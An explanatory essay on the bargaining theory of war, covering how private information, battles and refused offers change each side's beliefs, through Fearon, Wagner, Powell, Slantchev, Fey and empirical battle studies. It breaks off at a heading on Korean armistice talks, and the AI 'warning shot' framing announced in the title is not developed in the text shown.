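# How fighting reveals information, and what AI warning shots could teach

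## Why would two sides fight before they settle?

The bargaining theory of war is a family of models in international relations that treat war as a dispute over how to divide something, such as territory or influence. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) describe war in these terms as a failure of bargaining. One branch of the theory centers on private information, which is what each side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other side does not. Because of this private information, the two sides expect different results from a war. Fighting shows them whose expectations were wrong, and they settle once their expectations are close enough. AI "warning shots" are AI incidents or demonstrations, short of catastrophe, that give evidence of a larger danger. They raise a similar question about whether such an event would bring people who disagree about the danger closer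 together.

### The settlement range

War destroys things that both sides would rather keep, so both would have done better to agree at the start on whatever division the war ends in. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called this the central puzzle about war and argued that most existing explanations did not address it. Neither the lack of a world government to stop states from attacking each other nor a state's expectation of gaining more from a war than it loses explains why the two sides passed over a deal that would have left both better off.

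Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100. War costs each of them 10, the winner takes everything, and A wins with probability 0.6. War is then worth 50 to A (60 minus 10) and 30 to B (40 minus 10). A prefers any share above 50 to war, and B would rather give A any share below 70 than fight. The divisions that both sides prefer to war, those that give A between 50 and 70, are called the settlement range. Its width is the sum of the two costs. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would run from 70 to 90. Being weaker therefore gets a state a worse deal but does not by itself lead to war.

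Fearon's version of this result assumes that the two sides accept that there is some true probability of victory, do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and can divide the prize finely. He thought the last assumption less restrictive than it looks, since states can add money or other issues to a deal. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. These models measure the "cost" of war relative to the stakes, so a state that cares a great deal about the prize has a low cost even if it expects heavy casualties.

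The trouble starts when the two sides hold different estimates. Let *p* be A's estimate of its own chance of winning and *q* be B's estimate of that same chance. Let *c* and *d* be the costs of war to A and to B, as shares of the prize. A demands at least *p* − *c*, and B concedes at most *q* + *d*. A deal exists when *p* − *c* is no larger than *q* + *d*, which rearranges to:

*p* − *q* ≤ *c* + *d*

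A settlement range exists when A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that same chance by no more than the two sides' combined costs divided by the prize. If the prize is 100 and fighting costs each side 10, A's estimate can be at most 0.2 higher than B's.

| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | A demands at least | B concedes at most | Settlement range |
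|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 50 | 70 | 50 to 70 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 60 | 60 | exactly 60 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 70 | 50 | none |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 30 | 90 | 30 to 90 |

Only optimism does the damage here. When each side underrates itself, as in the bottom row, the range gets wider.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey had similarly argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." Under the inequality, a small disagreement does not lead to war, because the damage from fighting gives both sides a reason to settle. When war would do less damage, a smaller disagreement may be enough to start one.

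### Why the two sides cannot just compare notes

Blainey attributed the disagreement largely to moods and national self-deception. Fearon asked whether perfectly rational leaders could disagree in the same way. He borrowed the game theorist John Harsanyi's argument that two rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. If rational leaders disagree, then at least one must know something the other does not. But each should then realize that their own estimate is suspect, and both could gain by sharing what they know. Lack of information therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because something must also stop the two sides from sharing it.

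Fearon also showed that war can happen even when both sides agree about their relative strength. Suppose both states in the example agree that A's chance is 0.6, but A does not know whether war would cost B 10 or 30. These two possible versions of B are called *types*. Either type would accept a demand for 70, but only the high-cost type would accept a demand for 90. The low-cost type would fight instead, and war is worth 50 to A. If A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B's costs are high, demanding 90 brings A 74 on average, compared with a certain 70 from the smaller demand. A rational A therefore demands 90 and accepts a 40 percent chance of war.

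Fearon argues that A can't learn B's costs by asking, because B would say whatever leads to the smallest demand. If B's costs were high, it would still claim they were low, so A learns nothing from the reply and makes the same demand as before. On 18 July 1914 the German secretary of state wrote to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect on German beliefs because a bluffing Russia would have given the same one.

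A state can try to back its words with actions, such as mobilizing troops or signing an alliance. These actions carry information only if a weaker or less determined state would hesitate to take them, and such actions tend to raise the risk of war. They therefore reduce uncertainty but don't reliably prevent war.

Fearon uses the 1904 war between Russia and Japan as an example of disagreement about strength. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once, so the two estimates add up to well over one. Japan was better informed because it had a far superior intelligence service and knew what a decade of reform and training had done for its army. Russia made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria in the proposals the two governments exchanged in 1903. Japan had an obvious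 interest in correcting the Russian estimate but no good way to do it, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

Private information is one of Fearon's two main explanations for war. The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to war, but the deal fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it later.

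### War as part of the bargaining

In all the arithmetic so far, war is a single event. Bargaining stops, one random draw decides the winner, and both sides suffer losses. This is a *costly-lottery model*. Any information the war produces comes too late to use, since there is nothing left to bargain over.

Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, argued that a model in which war follows entirely from one choice made beforehand can only mislead. Nearly all wars, he wrote, end because the states agree to stop while they could still fight. An explanation of war therefore has to cover why states must fight *before* they reach agreement. On this view, fighting is part of bargaining rather than an alternative to it.

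"Nearly all" may be too strong. *Words of War* (Min, 2025) reports that two-thirds of interstate conflicts over the last two centuries ended through negotiated agreement. The other third were not necessarily fights to the finish, because a government can surrender, or both armies can stop, with plenty of soldiers left. Min's data also give some support to Wagner's more important point, that enemies negotiate during wars. According to the UCLA International Institute, the datasets cover 92 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 and record 189 periods of negotiation, an average of about two per war.

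Wagner criticizes the costly lottery by separating two readings of it, in a passage reproduced in student notes on his article, archived as Wikisum's *Wagner*. The lottery might represent a purely military contest that runs until one side can no longer fight, but few historical wars fit that description. Or it might represent what the states expect from the whole war, including the terms of some later settlement. In that case, the 0.6 in the example is a forecast of how the wartime bargaining will turn out, and the model assumes that forecast when it needed to explain where it comes from.

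Wagner's alternative starts from a distinction made by Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, between "absolute" war, which aims to disarm the enemy completely, and the more limited wars that states usually fight. In Wagner's model, the two sides trade offers while they fight. One proposes a division, the other accepts it or makes a counteroffer, and both suffer losses in each round of fighting. If they never agree, the war continues until one side is helpless. Wars seldom go that far, but the possibility shapes every offer, because each side compares the offer with what it expects from fighting to the finish. The distribution of power, meaning each side's chance of winning such a fight, therefore matters most.

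If both sides knew the distribution of power and the costs of war, they would settle at once, so war requires some disagreement about these. When they disagree, a battle can change what the enemy expects from the rest of the war, as well as wear down its army. Wagner compared fighting to "an experiment that allows states to test competing hypotheses" about how a fight to the finish would end. Later writers built on this with *costly-process models*, in which war is a series of battles and the sides can settle between battles.

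Fearon's argument about talk helps explain why two sides would accept the losses of fighting to learn about each other's strength. A weak state can issue the same ultimatum as a strong one and lose nothing by it, but it can't as easily win the same battles. Because information from fighting is harder to manipulate than information from diplomacy, it can change estimates of strength that diplomacy can't.

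The two sides do not need to agree fully to settle. In the example with estimates of 0.8 and 0.4, a deal becomes possible once the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2. After fighting starts, however, only the losses still to come count. If each side has only 5 left to lose by fighting on, the gap has to fall to 0.1.

### When strength is easy to prove

All of this assumes that a strong state has no easy way to prove its strength, but *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) argues that it often does. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, about 1,200 Union infantry held the town of Munfordville, Kentucky. They had already beaten off one Confederate force when a Confederate army of about 24,000 arrived and demanded their surrender. The Union commander, John Wilder, had heard similar claims before, so he asked to see the army for himself. A Confederate general let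 him ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered. In 1887, during a difficult negotiation, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador Germany's secret treaty with Austria, and Russia accepted his terms.

If such proofs are available, the standard account is incomplete, because states could learn the distribution of power without a battle. Strong states should prove their strength and get a favorable settlement. Weak states could no longer bluff, since failing to offer proof would reveal their weakness.

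Lindsey argues that states still keep their secrets because surprise wins battles. An opponent that knows a state's strength may offer it more, but will also prepare for the attack the state is planning. Sometimes surprise is worth more to the state than a better deal.

In an illustration of his model, the prize is again worth 100 and war costs each side 5. The attacker has a well-known line of attack that wins with probability 0.48 if the defender has prepared for it and 0.6 if not. A strong type of attacker also has a hidden plan, which wins with probability 0.6 if the defender has prepared for it and 0.75 if not. If the strong type reveals the plan, the two sides settle and it gets 60. If it keeps the plan secret and fights, it gets 55 on average when the defender has prepared for the plan and 70 when the defender has not. The strong type therefore does better by fighting if the chance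 that the defender is unprepared for the plan is more than one in three.

A weak type has no hidden plan worth using. If it admits this, it gets 48. If it fights, it gets 55 when the defender has wasted effort guarding against one and 43 otherwise, so it prefers to fight when the chance of that mistake is above about 42 percent. A defender who splits its preparations roughly evenly therefore gives both types a reason to fight. The defender could prevent the fight with a generous enough offer, but if it thinks the strong type is unlikely, it would rather risk fighting.

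This only works when war does fairly little harm to each side. If it does 10 units of harm to each, a strong attacker would fight only if the defender mistook it for a weak one two times in three, and a weak attacker would fight only if the defender made the opposite mistake five times in six. The same defender cannot do both. If only strong attackers were willing to fight, the decision to fight would itself reveal their strength, so they would do better to reveal it and settle.

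The Gulf War of 1991 is Lindsey's main case. American planners expected about 10,000 casualties from a direct assault on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, which the White House considered unacceptable. Iraqi leaders also doubted that the United States would accept such losses, so they did not expect it to attack. They did not foresee the "left hook", an armored sweep through the desert to the west, for which the Americans expected 3,000 to 5,000 casualties. The United States could easily have proved that the sweep was feasible, because it relied on satellite navigation, mostly with commercial receivers that Iraqi agents could have bought in sporting goods stores. But Iraq could then have moved its best troops west. The case is good evidence that the United States gained from secrecy, but weaker evidence that disclosure would have produced a deal, since nobody knows whether Iraq would have left Kuwait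 on learning of the plan.

Unlike the inequality above, Lindsey's account also allows for wars that begin because one side overestimates the other. In 1756 the British government wrongly believed that France could invade England across the Channel. This pessimism did not preserve peace, because it led Britain to keep an unnecessarily strong fleet at home and leave the Mediterranean island of Minorca short of defenders, and France took the island.

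This complicates Wagner's experiment, because battles may reveal the overall balance of forces, but a long war keeps producing new plans and weapons, each of them a new secret. Two sides could agree on how strong their armies are and still keep fighting because one has thought of something the other has not.

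## How does fighting change what each side believes?

If fighting is an experiment, as Wagner put it, how much each side learns from a battle depends on how much more likely the result was under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief on new evidence, makes this exact. It is simplest in terms of odds:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)*

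Suppose state A thinks state B is equally likely to be strong or weak. In each round of fighting, a strong B has a 0.1 chance of collapsing and a weak B has a 0.3 chance. If B gets through one round, the odds that it is strong rise from even to 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3 to 1. After three rounds without a collapse, the odds are (0.9/0.7)³, or about 2.1 to 1, a probability of 68 percent. After ten rounds, they are about 12 to 1. A's belief shifts this way even if strong and weak opponents behave identically.

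*Armed Conflict Bargaining* (Fearon and Jin, 2021) points out that A learns something from the fact that B is still fighting only if strong and weak opponents differ in how likely they are to last that long. Suppose that in each round a strong B has a 0.2 chance of winning the war outright and a 0.1 chance of losing it, while a weak B has a 0.1 chance of winning and a 0.2 chance of losing. Both types then have a 0.7 chance of getting through the round without a result, so A learns nothing from ten inconclusive rounds, even though a strong B is twice as likely to win the war eventually. Many small rural insurgencies are more informative. The rebels have almost no chance of overthrowing the government, and the open question is whether the government can crush them, so each year they survive is some evidence that it can't.

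### Starting from different beliefs

*Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam, 2004) models a war in which the two sides learn only from battles. Each battle moves the war a step toward one side's total victory. The sides begin with different beliefs about how the war will go, and this difference doesn't depend on either side having secret information.

To see how battles could settle such a disagreement, suppose A's chance of winning the war is 0.8 if its army is the better one and 0.3 if not. A puts the odds that its army is better at 4 to 1 in favor, and B puts them at 4 to 1 against. A therefore estimates its chance of winning at 0.7, while B estimates A's chance at 0.4. If war costs each side 10 out of a prize of 100, their combined costs are 0.2 of the prize. The gap of 0.3 between their estimates is larger than that, so they can't reach a deal.

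Both sides then watch the same battles and multiply their odds by the same number. Once the results are five times as likely if A's army is better, A's odds are 20 to 1 and B's are 1.25 to 1. Their estimates of A's chance of winning are about 0.78 and 0.58. The gap is just under 0.2, so they can settle if each still has 10 to lose by fighting on. A's odds are still sixteen times B's, as they were at the start, so the two sides still disagree about whose army is better. A run of results favoring one side brings the estimates closer, but a reversal can push them apart again.

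Smith and Stam find that after a long war, a later dispute between the same states is less likely to turn into another war. If it does, the new war is likely to be shorter if the last one was long and costly. This makes sense if a long war brings the two sides' estimates closer together than a short one does.

The model breaks with Harsanyi's argument about rational disagreement, which rests on what game theorists call the common priors assumption. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, accept that a model can be mathematically consistent without this assumption but reject Smith and Stam's reasons for dropping it. Slantchev (2002), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium in a Stochastic Bargaining Model*, objects that the two sides in an earlier version of the model ignore what they could learn from each other's behavior. In the example, A should have learned something just from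 B's refusal to settle.

### What a refusal reveals

In Robert Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004), the side that lacks information, A, learns from its opponent's behavior as well as from battles. A makes all the offers, but only its opponent, B, knows B's type. If B refuses an offer, the two sides fight, and one of them may collapse. If neither does, A learns from both B's refusal and B's survival.

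When B refuses an offer, A's odds change in the same way as after a battle. Suppose a strong B would always refuse a certain offer and a weak B would refuse it half the time. A refusal then doubles the odds that B is strong. If A starts from even odds, one refusal and one round without a collapse bring them to about 2.6 to 1, or a 72 percent chance that B is strong, which is more than A learned from three rounds of fighting alone.

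Weak types accept worse offers because they are more likely to collapse in the next battle. In a second example, B has the same chances of collapsing as before, but A now has a 0.2 chance of collapsing whenever B survives a round. Each side loses 4 per round, and the prize is again 100. Fighting to the finish is then worth 50 on average to a strong B, so it would accept an offer of 50.

Suppose A offers 38 and plans to offer 50 in the next round if B refuses. A weak B that holds out has a 0.3 chance of collapsing before the better offer arrives. Allowing for the cost of the round and the chance that A collapses first, holding out is worth 38 to a weak B, so it may as well accept. Holding out is worth 50 to a strong B, so it refuses. This is *screening*, making offers that weaker types accept and stronger types refuse so that the answer reveals the type.

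Screening is a gamble for A, which keeps 62 if B is weak. If B is strong, A has to fight a round first and keeps 42 on average, when it could have kept 50 by offering 50 at the start. If B is equally likely to be weak or strong, A keeps 52 on average by screening, so a rational A screens and risks a battle it could have avoided. Powell's model has a range of types, so A raises its offer in steps, and the weakest remaining types settle at each step.

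### Hidden costs and hidden power

Powell's results show that Wagner is only partly right about the need for battles, because whether the two sides have to fight depends on what B is hiding.

Suppose A knows how strong B is but not how much B would suffer from a war. In Fearon's example, A's tough demand worked against a B that would suffer a lot only because A had a single chance to make a demand. If A can make another offer an hour later, such a B does better to refuse and wait. It knows that A would rather improve the offer than fight, because A prefers even the terms that would satisfy the B least hurt by war to war itself. A gains almost nothing by opening with a tough demand. Economists call this the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase's argument that a monopolist will struggle to charge a high price today if it can't commit to keeping the price high tomorrow. In Powell's model, the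 fighting disappears as the number of offers A can make before the first battle grows. Fearon and Jin also find that the length of the war approaches zero as the time between offers approaches zero.

Doubt about B's strength is harder to resolve, because it leaves A unsure what war is worth to it. In the screening example, fighting to the finish is worth about 21 to A if B is strong and about 59 if B is weak, so conceding 50 makes sense only if B is strong. If A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B is weak, war is worth about 52 to A on average. That is more than the 50 A would keep by offering terms that even a strong B would accept, so A won't make that offer until it learns more. A can't learn enough from talk alone, because a weak B would also wait for a better offer if one were coming within the hour. The risk of a battle while waiting gives a weak B a reason to settle.

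Fearon and Jin compare this to buying a used car from someone who knows whether it is a lemon. The buyer is afraid to pay the price of a good car. But in war, the two sides can also learn from the fighting, as if haggling over the car while driving it across the country.

Powell showed that when the doubt is about power, the two sides may have to fight at least one battle, which supports Wagner. But A also learns from B's refusals, and when the doubt is about costs, the two sides may not need to fight a battle. Powell did not work out how long the fighting could last when offers come quickly. Fearon and Jin use a simpler version of the model with two types and find that wars lasting years are possible under reasonable assumptions.

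### When battles use up resources

Battles change what each side can do as well as what it believes. *A Bargaining Model of War and Peace* (2002), by Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner, includes both effects. An attacker makes offers to a defender that is either strong (more likely to win a battle) or weak (less likely). Both sides have limited resources, and each battle uses some up. If a side's resources fall below a certain level, it loses the war and everything it was bargaining over. Even a defender that has proved its strength may therefore have to accept poor terms if it has few resources left.

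In this model, war begins when the attacker underestimates the defender. The attacker demands something that only a weak defender would concede, and a strong defender fights to show that it doesn't have to. If the attacker already thought the defender was probably strong, it would demand less, and either type of defender would accept. The war lasts until the defender accepts an offer or one side runs out of resources. The terms depend on what the attacker believes by then and on what each side has left. In *Settling It on the Field*, Ramsay (2008) draws the same lesson from this model as from Smith and Stam's, that the two sides revise their estimates after battles until there are settlements both would accept.

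Filson and Werner solved the model only for a case with at most two battles. It can explain why a war starts and stops, but not why some wars go on for years. In *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War* (2007), they acknowledged that their earlier work had focused on "simple environments" and began to extend it.

### When both sides make offers

In Powell's model, B can only accept or refuse offers, and everything A learns points the same way, because each refusal and each round that B survives makes B look stronger. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) lets B make offers too and allows the evidence to conflict.

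In Slantchev's model, A and B take turns making offers. Whenever one side refuses an offer, they fight a battle over one of a fixed number of military objectives, such as forts, and whoever captures all of them wins the war. The better army can lose a battle, but this luck does not by itself cause fighting, because the two sides would settle at once if A knew how strong B was. But A does not know whether B is weak, middling or strong.

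A numerical example in Slantchev's 2006 correction, also titled *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, shows how evidence from refused offers and from battles combines. A starts out thinking there is a 60 percent chance that B is weak, a 36 percent chance that it is middling and a 4 percent chance that it is strong. A makes an offer that only a weak B would accept. If B refuses, A can rule out the weak type, and the chance that B is strong rises to 10 percent. They then fight a battle, which A would win 75 percent of the time against a middling B but only 15 percent of the time against a strong one. If A loses, the chance that B is strong rises to 27 percent. If A wins, it falls to about 2 percent, which is lower than A's estimate before the offer.

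A could not have ruled out that B was weak from battles alone, because even a weak army sometimes wins. Slantchev therefore argues that the two sides learn more from bargaining than from fighting. Battles still limit how long a weak B can pretend to be strong.

Slantchev's Principle of Convergence is that fighting loses its use once the two sides have learned enough to agree on how likely each outcome is. If both think A has a 60 percent chance of winning, they can settle even though neither knows who would win a fight to the finish. The principle therefore also covers wars that end while the result is still open, whereas many earlier writers had thought that a war ends only when both sides can see who is winning.

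On this account, a state doesn't have to expect victory to start a war either. If its opponent thinks it may be stronger than it is, a weak state can fight briefly and settle for more than it would have gotten if the opponent had known its true strength. Filson and Werner's model can't produce this result, because it has only two types. The same uncertainty hurts strong states, which have to fight to prove their strength, so Slantchev predicts that they will try to reveal it. The American planners in Lindsey's account of the Gulf War hid theirs to protect a surprise attack. Slantchev's model doesn't cover this motive, because in it an opponent that learns the truth can't use it to prepare a better defense.

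### The 2006 correction

Slantchev's original Proposition 2 described a war between two patient sides, A and B. A opens with an offer that only a weak B accepts. If B refuses, they fight a battle, and then B makes the next offer. A middling B offers terms that A accepts. A strong B deliberately demands more than A will accept, and they fight again. A now knows that B is strong and offers terms that B accepts. A therefore learns B's strength after at most two battles.

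When A receives the middling type's offer, it should be certain that B is middling, because only a middling B would make an acceptable offer at that point. The proof's mistake was to have A still allow for the chance that B was strong. Once A is certain, it expects to do better in the next battle and holds out for more, so an honest middling B has to concede more than Slantchev calculated.

A patient, middling B would then rather pretend to be strong. In the numerical example, when A holds six of ten objectives, a middling B gets 26 percent of the prize by making an honest offer. It can expect 56 percent if it makes a demand it knows A will refuse, fights a battle and waits for A's next offer.

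In the corrected version, the orderly sequence can still occur, but only if the two sides are moderately patient, and in some cases not even then. If they are very impatient, middling and strong types of B make the same acceptable offer. If they are very patient, both types make the same absurd demand, and A has to fight another battle before it can tell them apart by making its own offer. A strong B may then have to fight three battles instead of two to get its terms.

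A also stops screening if it becomes pessimistic enough. In the example with two remaining types, A keeps screening as long as it thinks the chance that B is strong is below a threshold, which is at least 30 percent at every stage of the war. Above that threshold, A offers terms that the strong type will accept, and the war ends without A learning which type it was fighting. Slantchev sees this as support for the Principle of Convergence, because the two sides need to learn only enough to make further delay unprofitable.

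The claim that bargaining is more informative than battle looks weaker after the correction, though Slantchev maintains that it and all the other substantive conclusions survive. When patient middling and strong types make the same demand, A learns nothing from it, so letting B make offers adds little in the case where wars last longest. A learns from bargaining mostly through B's answers to A's own offers, as in Powell's model.

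The claim also depends on both sides keeping any deal they accept, which Powell, Filson and Werner, and Slantchev all assume. Fearon and Jin drop this assumption. If a weak B accepts a modest offer, it reveals that it is weak, and A can then demand more or go back to war, so a weak B may be afraid to accept. After a few serious offers at most, A makes only offers that both sides know B will refuse, and A's beliefs change only through the fighting. When the fighting has made A pessimistic enough, it suddenly makes an offer that B is certain to accept. Fearon and Jin think this fits the historical record better than a steady exchange of improving offers, since states often fight for long periods over incompatible demands and then turn abruptly to serious talks. If they are right, most of the learning comes from battles rather than offers, at least when neither side trusts the other to keep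 a deal.

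## Does learning from battle bring wars to an end?

In the models described so far, learning from battles makes a settlement easier to reach. Fey (2015), in *Learning to Fight*, agreed that this holds in the very long run, but found that in the short run, news from the battlefield can make war more likely than it would be without that news.

### When news makes a deal less likely

Fey's model returns to a single, final offer. A demands a share of the prize, and B accepts or fights. B knows A's chance of winning a war, but A does not and starts out treating every chance from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Before making its demand, A sees the result of one skirmish, which goes well for A with a probability equal to its true chance of winning the war. The skirmish is therefore more likely to go well if A is strong, but it can also go well if A is weak.

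Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting. If A demands 90, B refuses whenever A's true chance of winning is below 80 percent, because B then expects more than 10 from war. Without a skirmish, 90 is A's best demand. Asking for 1 more would gain A 1 in the 20 percent of cases where B accepts. It would also add a 1 percent risk of a war that leaves A 20 worse off, since A would lose its own 10 and the extra 10 that B would have given up to avoid fighting. The expected gain and loss are equal, so A has no reason to raise its demand.

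The same calculation after a skirmish gives these results:

| News from the skirmish | A demands | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80% |
| Bad | 70 | 84% |
| Good | 92 | 67% |

Let *C* be the two sides' combined costs as a share of the prize (here 0.2). The risk of war is 1 − *C* without a skirmish, 1 − 4*C*² after a bad skirmish, and (√(1 + *C*²) − *C*)² after a good one.

Whichever way the skirmish goes, it makes A less uncertain, reducing the variance of its belief by a third. But bad news also means that B is probably strong, and if A still demanded 90, the risk of war would be 96 percent. Cutting the demand to 70 lowers the risk to 84 percent. A would have to cut its demand to about 65 to bring the risk back to 80 percent. It won't, because it would give up 5 to every B that would have accepted 70 and avoid too few wars to make up for the loss.

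Bad news raises the risk only if the combined costs are less than a quarter of the prize. Good news can raise it too, but only if the costs are more than about three quarters of the prize. Good and bad news are equally likely in advance, so in the example a skirmish raises the risk half the time, but the average risk afterward is about 76 percent, which is still lower than 80. When the two sides' costs are equal, Fey's formulas give a lower average risk after one skirmish than before it for any combined cost below half the prize.

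More skirmishes don't remove the problem quickly. If war costs each side 5 and A sees five skirmishes, there is a one in six chance that all of them go badly, and the risk of war is then about 95 percent instead of 90. Fey also proved that for any number of skirmishes, there are costs low enough that every set of results except all successes raises the risk. The increase is small, because war is already almost certain when costs are that low. For any given costs, the risk falls to zero as the number of skirmishes grows.

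Fey then let A make an offer before the skirmish as well as after it. Every type of B refuses the first offer, so A learns nothing from the refusal. In Powell's model, weak types accept early because holding out means fighting a battle they might lose, whereas in Fey's model B suffers no losses by waiting for the skirmish. Real battles do cause losses, so Fey's result may depend on an assumption that fits spying or watching someone else's war better than it fits fighting.

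### Learning in secret

States also learn about themselves in private, for example through secret exercises and weapons tests. In *Learning When to Fight*, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) model two states, A and B, where B starts out knowing no more about its own strength than A does. B can spend resources to find out, and A can't tell whether it has done so. A then makes a final offer.

Suppose B's chance of winning is somewhere between 35 and 65 percent, the prize is again worth 100, and war costs each side 10. If B hasn't learned its strength, it expects 40 from war and accepts an offer of 40. But knowing its strength is most useful to B when an offer leaves it undecided between accepting and fighting, as this one does. If learning costs B less than about 1.7, it always learns. A then offers 45 to reduce the risk of war, but a third of the time B finds that it is strong enough to fight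 anyway. If learning costs more than 3.75, B doesn't learn, accepts 40, and there is no war.

The risk of war is highest between these two levels, climbing to about 43 percent as the cost of learning approaches 3.75. If A offered 45, B would not think learning worth the cost, but if B never learned, A would offer only 40. So A offers something between 40 and 45, and B learns most of the time. As the cost of learning rises, the offer has to fall for learning to remain worthwhile to B. B then learns a little less often, but when it does learn, it rejects the offer more often.

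If A is much less certain of B's strength, moderate learning costs cause war in another way. A sometimes makes a low offer that suits a B that knows its own strength. A B that hasn't learned its strength rejects the offer, though learning might have shown that it was weak enough to accept. In that case, more private information would have meant less war. Gibilisco and colleagues conclude that a correlation between private information and war is hard to read as evidence for or against the bargaining models, because states partly choose how much private information there is.

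### Why two well-informed sides might keep fighting

Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that private information explains long wars poorly, because after years of fighting the two sides should know each other's strength fairly well. He put more weight on commitment problems, especially those caused by large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power.

To see how such a shift can cause war, suppose A and B must divide a prize worth 100 this year and another worth 100 next year. A has a 75 percent chance of winning a war this year, but B is growing stronger, and by next year A's chance will be only 20 percent. A war this year would decide who gets both prizes, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. On average, A would end up with 140 and B with 40, so both would prefer a deal that gives A 150 and B 50.

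A can get at most 100 this year, so to match the 150 A expects from fighting now, B would have to leave it 50 next year. But next year B could get 70 by fighting, so it won't leave A more than 30. Even if B hands over all of this year's prize, A can count on at most 130. A therefore attacks, although both sides agree on every number. Better information would not prevent the war, because neither side was wrong. The war ends only when fighting changes the facts, perhaps by destroying B's ability to grow, or when one side wins.

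Powell traced some other causes of war to the same mechanism. If two states are dividing something worth 100, and whichever attacks first has a 65 percent chance of winning it, each can expect 55 from a surprise attack after the costs of fighting. No division of 100 gives both of them 55. A state may also refuse to give up a strategic hill because losing it would leave the state weaker in the next dispute.

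Fearon's *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (2007), an early version of the argument that Fearon and Jin later made, combines the two explanations. Each side has private information but avoids making serious offers, because the enemy could take such an offer as a sign of weakness and demand more.

Min's data fit this picture better than one in which the two sides steadily exchange offers. In *Quantifying Two Centuries of War*, a chapter of *Words of War*, Min finds talks on only 17 percent of 36,834 days of war. Undiscovered secret talks would raise the figure somewhat. The count can't show why the two sides didn't talk on the other days, since states that expect to win also have little reason to talk.

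### What the battle data show

Ramsay tested the learning argument on individual battles, using a US Army dataset of 379 battles between 35 pairs of enemies in the twentieth century. For each pair, he added up the days of battle so far and asked how likely the war was to end after the latest battle. If battles teach the two sides who would win a fight to the finish, this chance should generally rise as the days of battle add up.

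The chance of a war ending rose for the first 30 to 40 days of battle, then fell for a long stretch, and rose again only in the very longest wars. After 250 to 300 days of battle, a war was less likely to end than it had been after the first battle. Ramsay found little support for the idea that battles gradually bring the two sides' estimates together, but fairly robust support for screening. In screening, some states bluff their way into a war and settle soon after the enemy calls the bluff, so the wars that continue are between states that really do want to fight.

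The decline does not prove that learning stops, because the wars that are easiest to settle end first. The average chance of peace could therefore fall even if each remaining war were getting easier to settle. Each day of battle also counts the same, however surprising its result. Ramsay tried to measure surprise by comparing each side's losses in a battle with its earlier losses. The chance of the war ending was 25 percent for the most surprising battles and 8 percent for the least surprising, but this difference was not statistically significant. The dataset leaves out naval battles and consists mostly of wars involving Western powers or Israel. The curve kept its shape when Ramsay removed the Second World War or the Arab-Israeli wars.

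Ramsay also found that a war was less likely to end the further ahead the initiator was in battles won. Winners may have raised their demands, as A does in Fey's model, or they may have been pressing on toward a victory they already expected. Fey argues that tests for an average effect should give mixed results, because some battles hasten peace and others delay it. This is only partly convincing, since in Fey's example a skirmish lowers the risk of war on average. But the reduction is only about four percentage points, which could easily go undetected in a sample of 379 battles.

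Weisiger (2016), in *Learning from the Battlefield*, found more support for the idea that learning from battle ends wars. The study used estimates of when battle deaths occurred in every interstate war on the Correlates of War list, a standard dataset. Settlement was more likely after more extensive fighting, and states were more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results had gotten worse. Short bursts of intense fighting did not make settlement more likely.

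This is hard to reconcile with the long decline Ramsay found, but the two studies cover different wars and measure fighting differently. Deaths are also an ambiguous measure of information. They weaken an army and make a war harder to bear, so they could lead to settlement even if nobody learned anything. The result for short bursts is some evidence against that explanation, because if suffering alone ended wars, a sudden rise in deaths should also make settlement more likely.

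Weisiger found that some of the learning happens through a change of leader. A government's estimate can therefore change even if no individual leader changes their mind. New leaders with no political ties to the leader in power when the war began were more likely to take over when it was going badly, and more likely to end it. This was especially true in autocracies.

An earlier book by the same author, *Logics of War* (2013), may help reconcile the findings. When leaders go to war expecting an easy victory, they usually learn their mistake quickly and with fairly few casualties. This matches the early rise in Ramsay's curve and suggests that the few very long and destructive wars need another explanation, such as a commitment problem.

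Other studies examine whether uncertainty makes wars more likely to start. Fey reports that Kaplow and Gartzke (2014) built a dataset on uncertainty about military strength and found preliminary support for the idea that less uncertainty means less conflict. Gibilisco and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Tchaouchev of the spread of cannon in the fifteenth century. It found that uncertainty about how well cannon worked fueled conflict at first, and that later demonstrations in battle reduced it by aligning states' beliefs. This is about as close as the historical evidence comes to Wagner's experiment, although cannon were a new weapon that everyone could watch, and an enemy's hidden strength is harder to observe.

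None of these studies observes beliefs directly. A measure of how hard it was to judge an enemy's strength does not show what leaders concluded, and they may have been confident anyway. Schub's *Are You Certain?* comes closer by measuring how certain American officials sounded in more than 850 texts from declassified documents on 44 Cold War crises. Schub finds that greater certainty can make war more likely when leaders are surer than they should be. But the texts record what officials told each other, which may differ from what they privately thought.

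### Two years of talks in Korea

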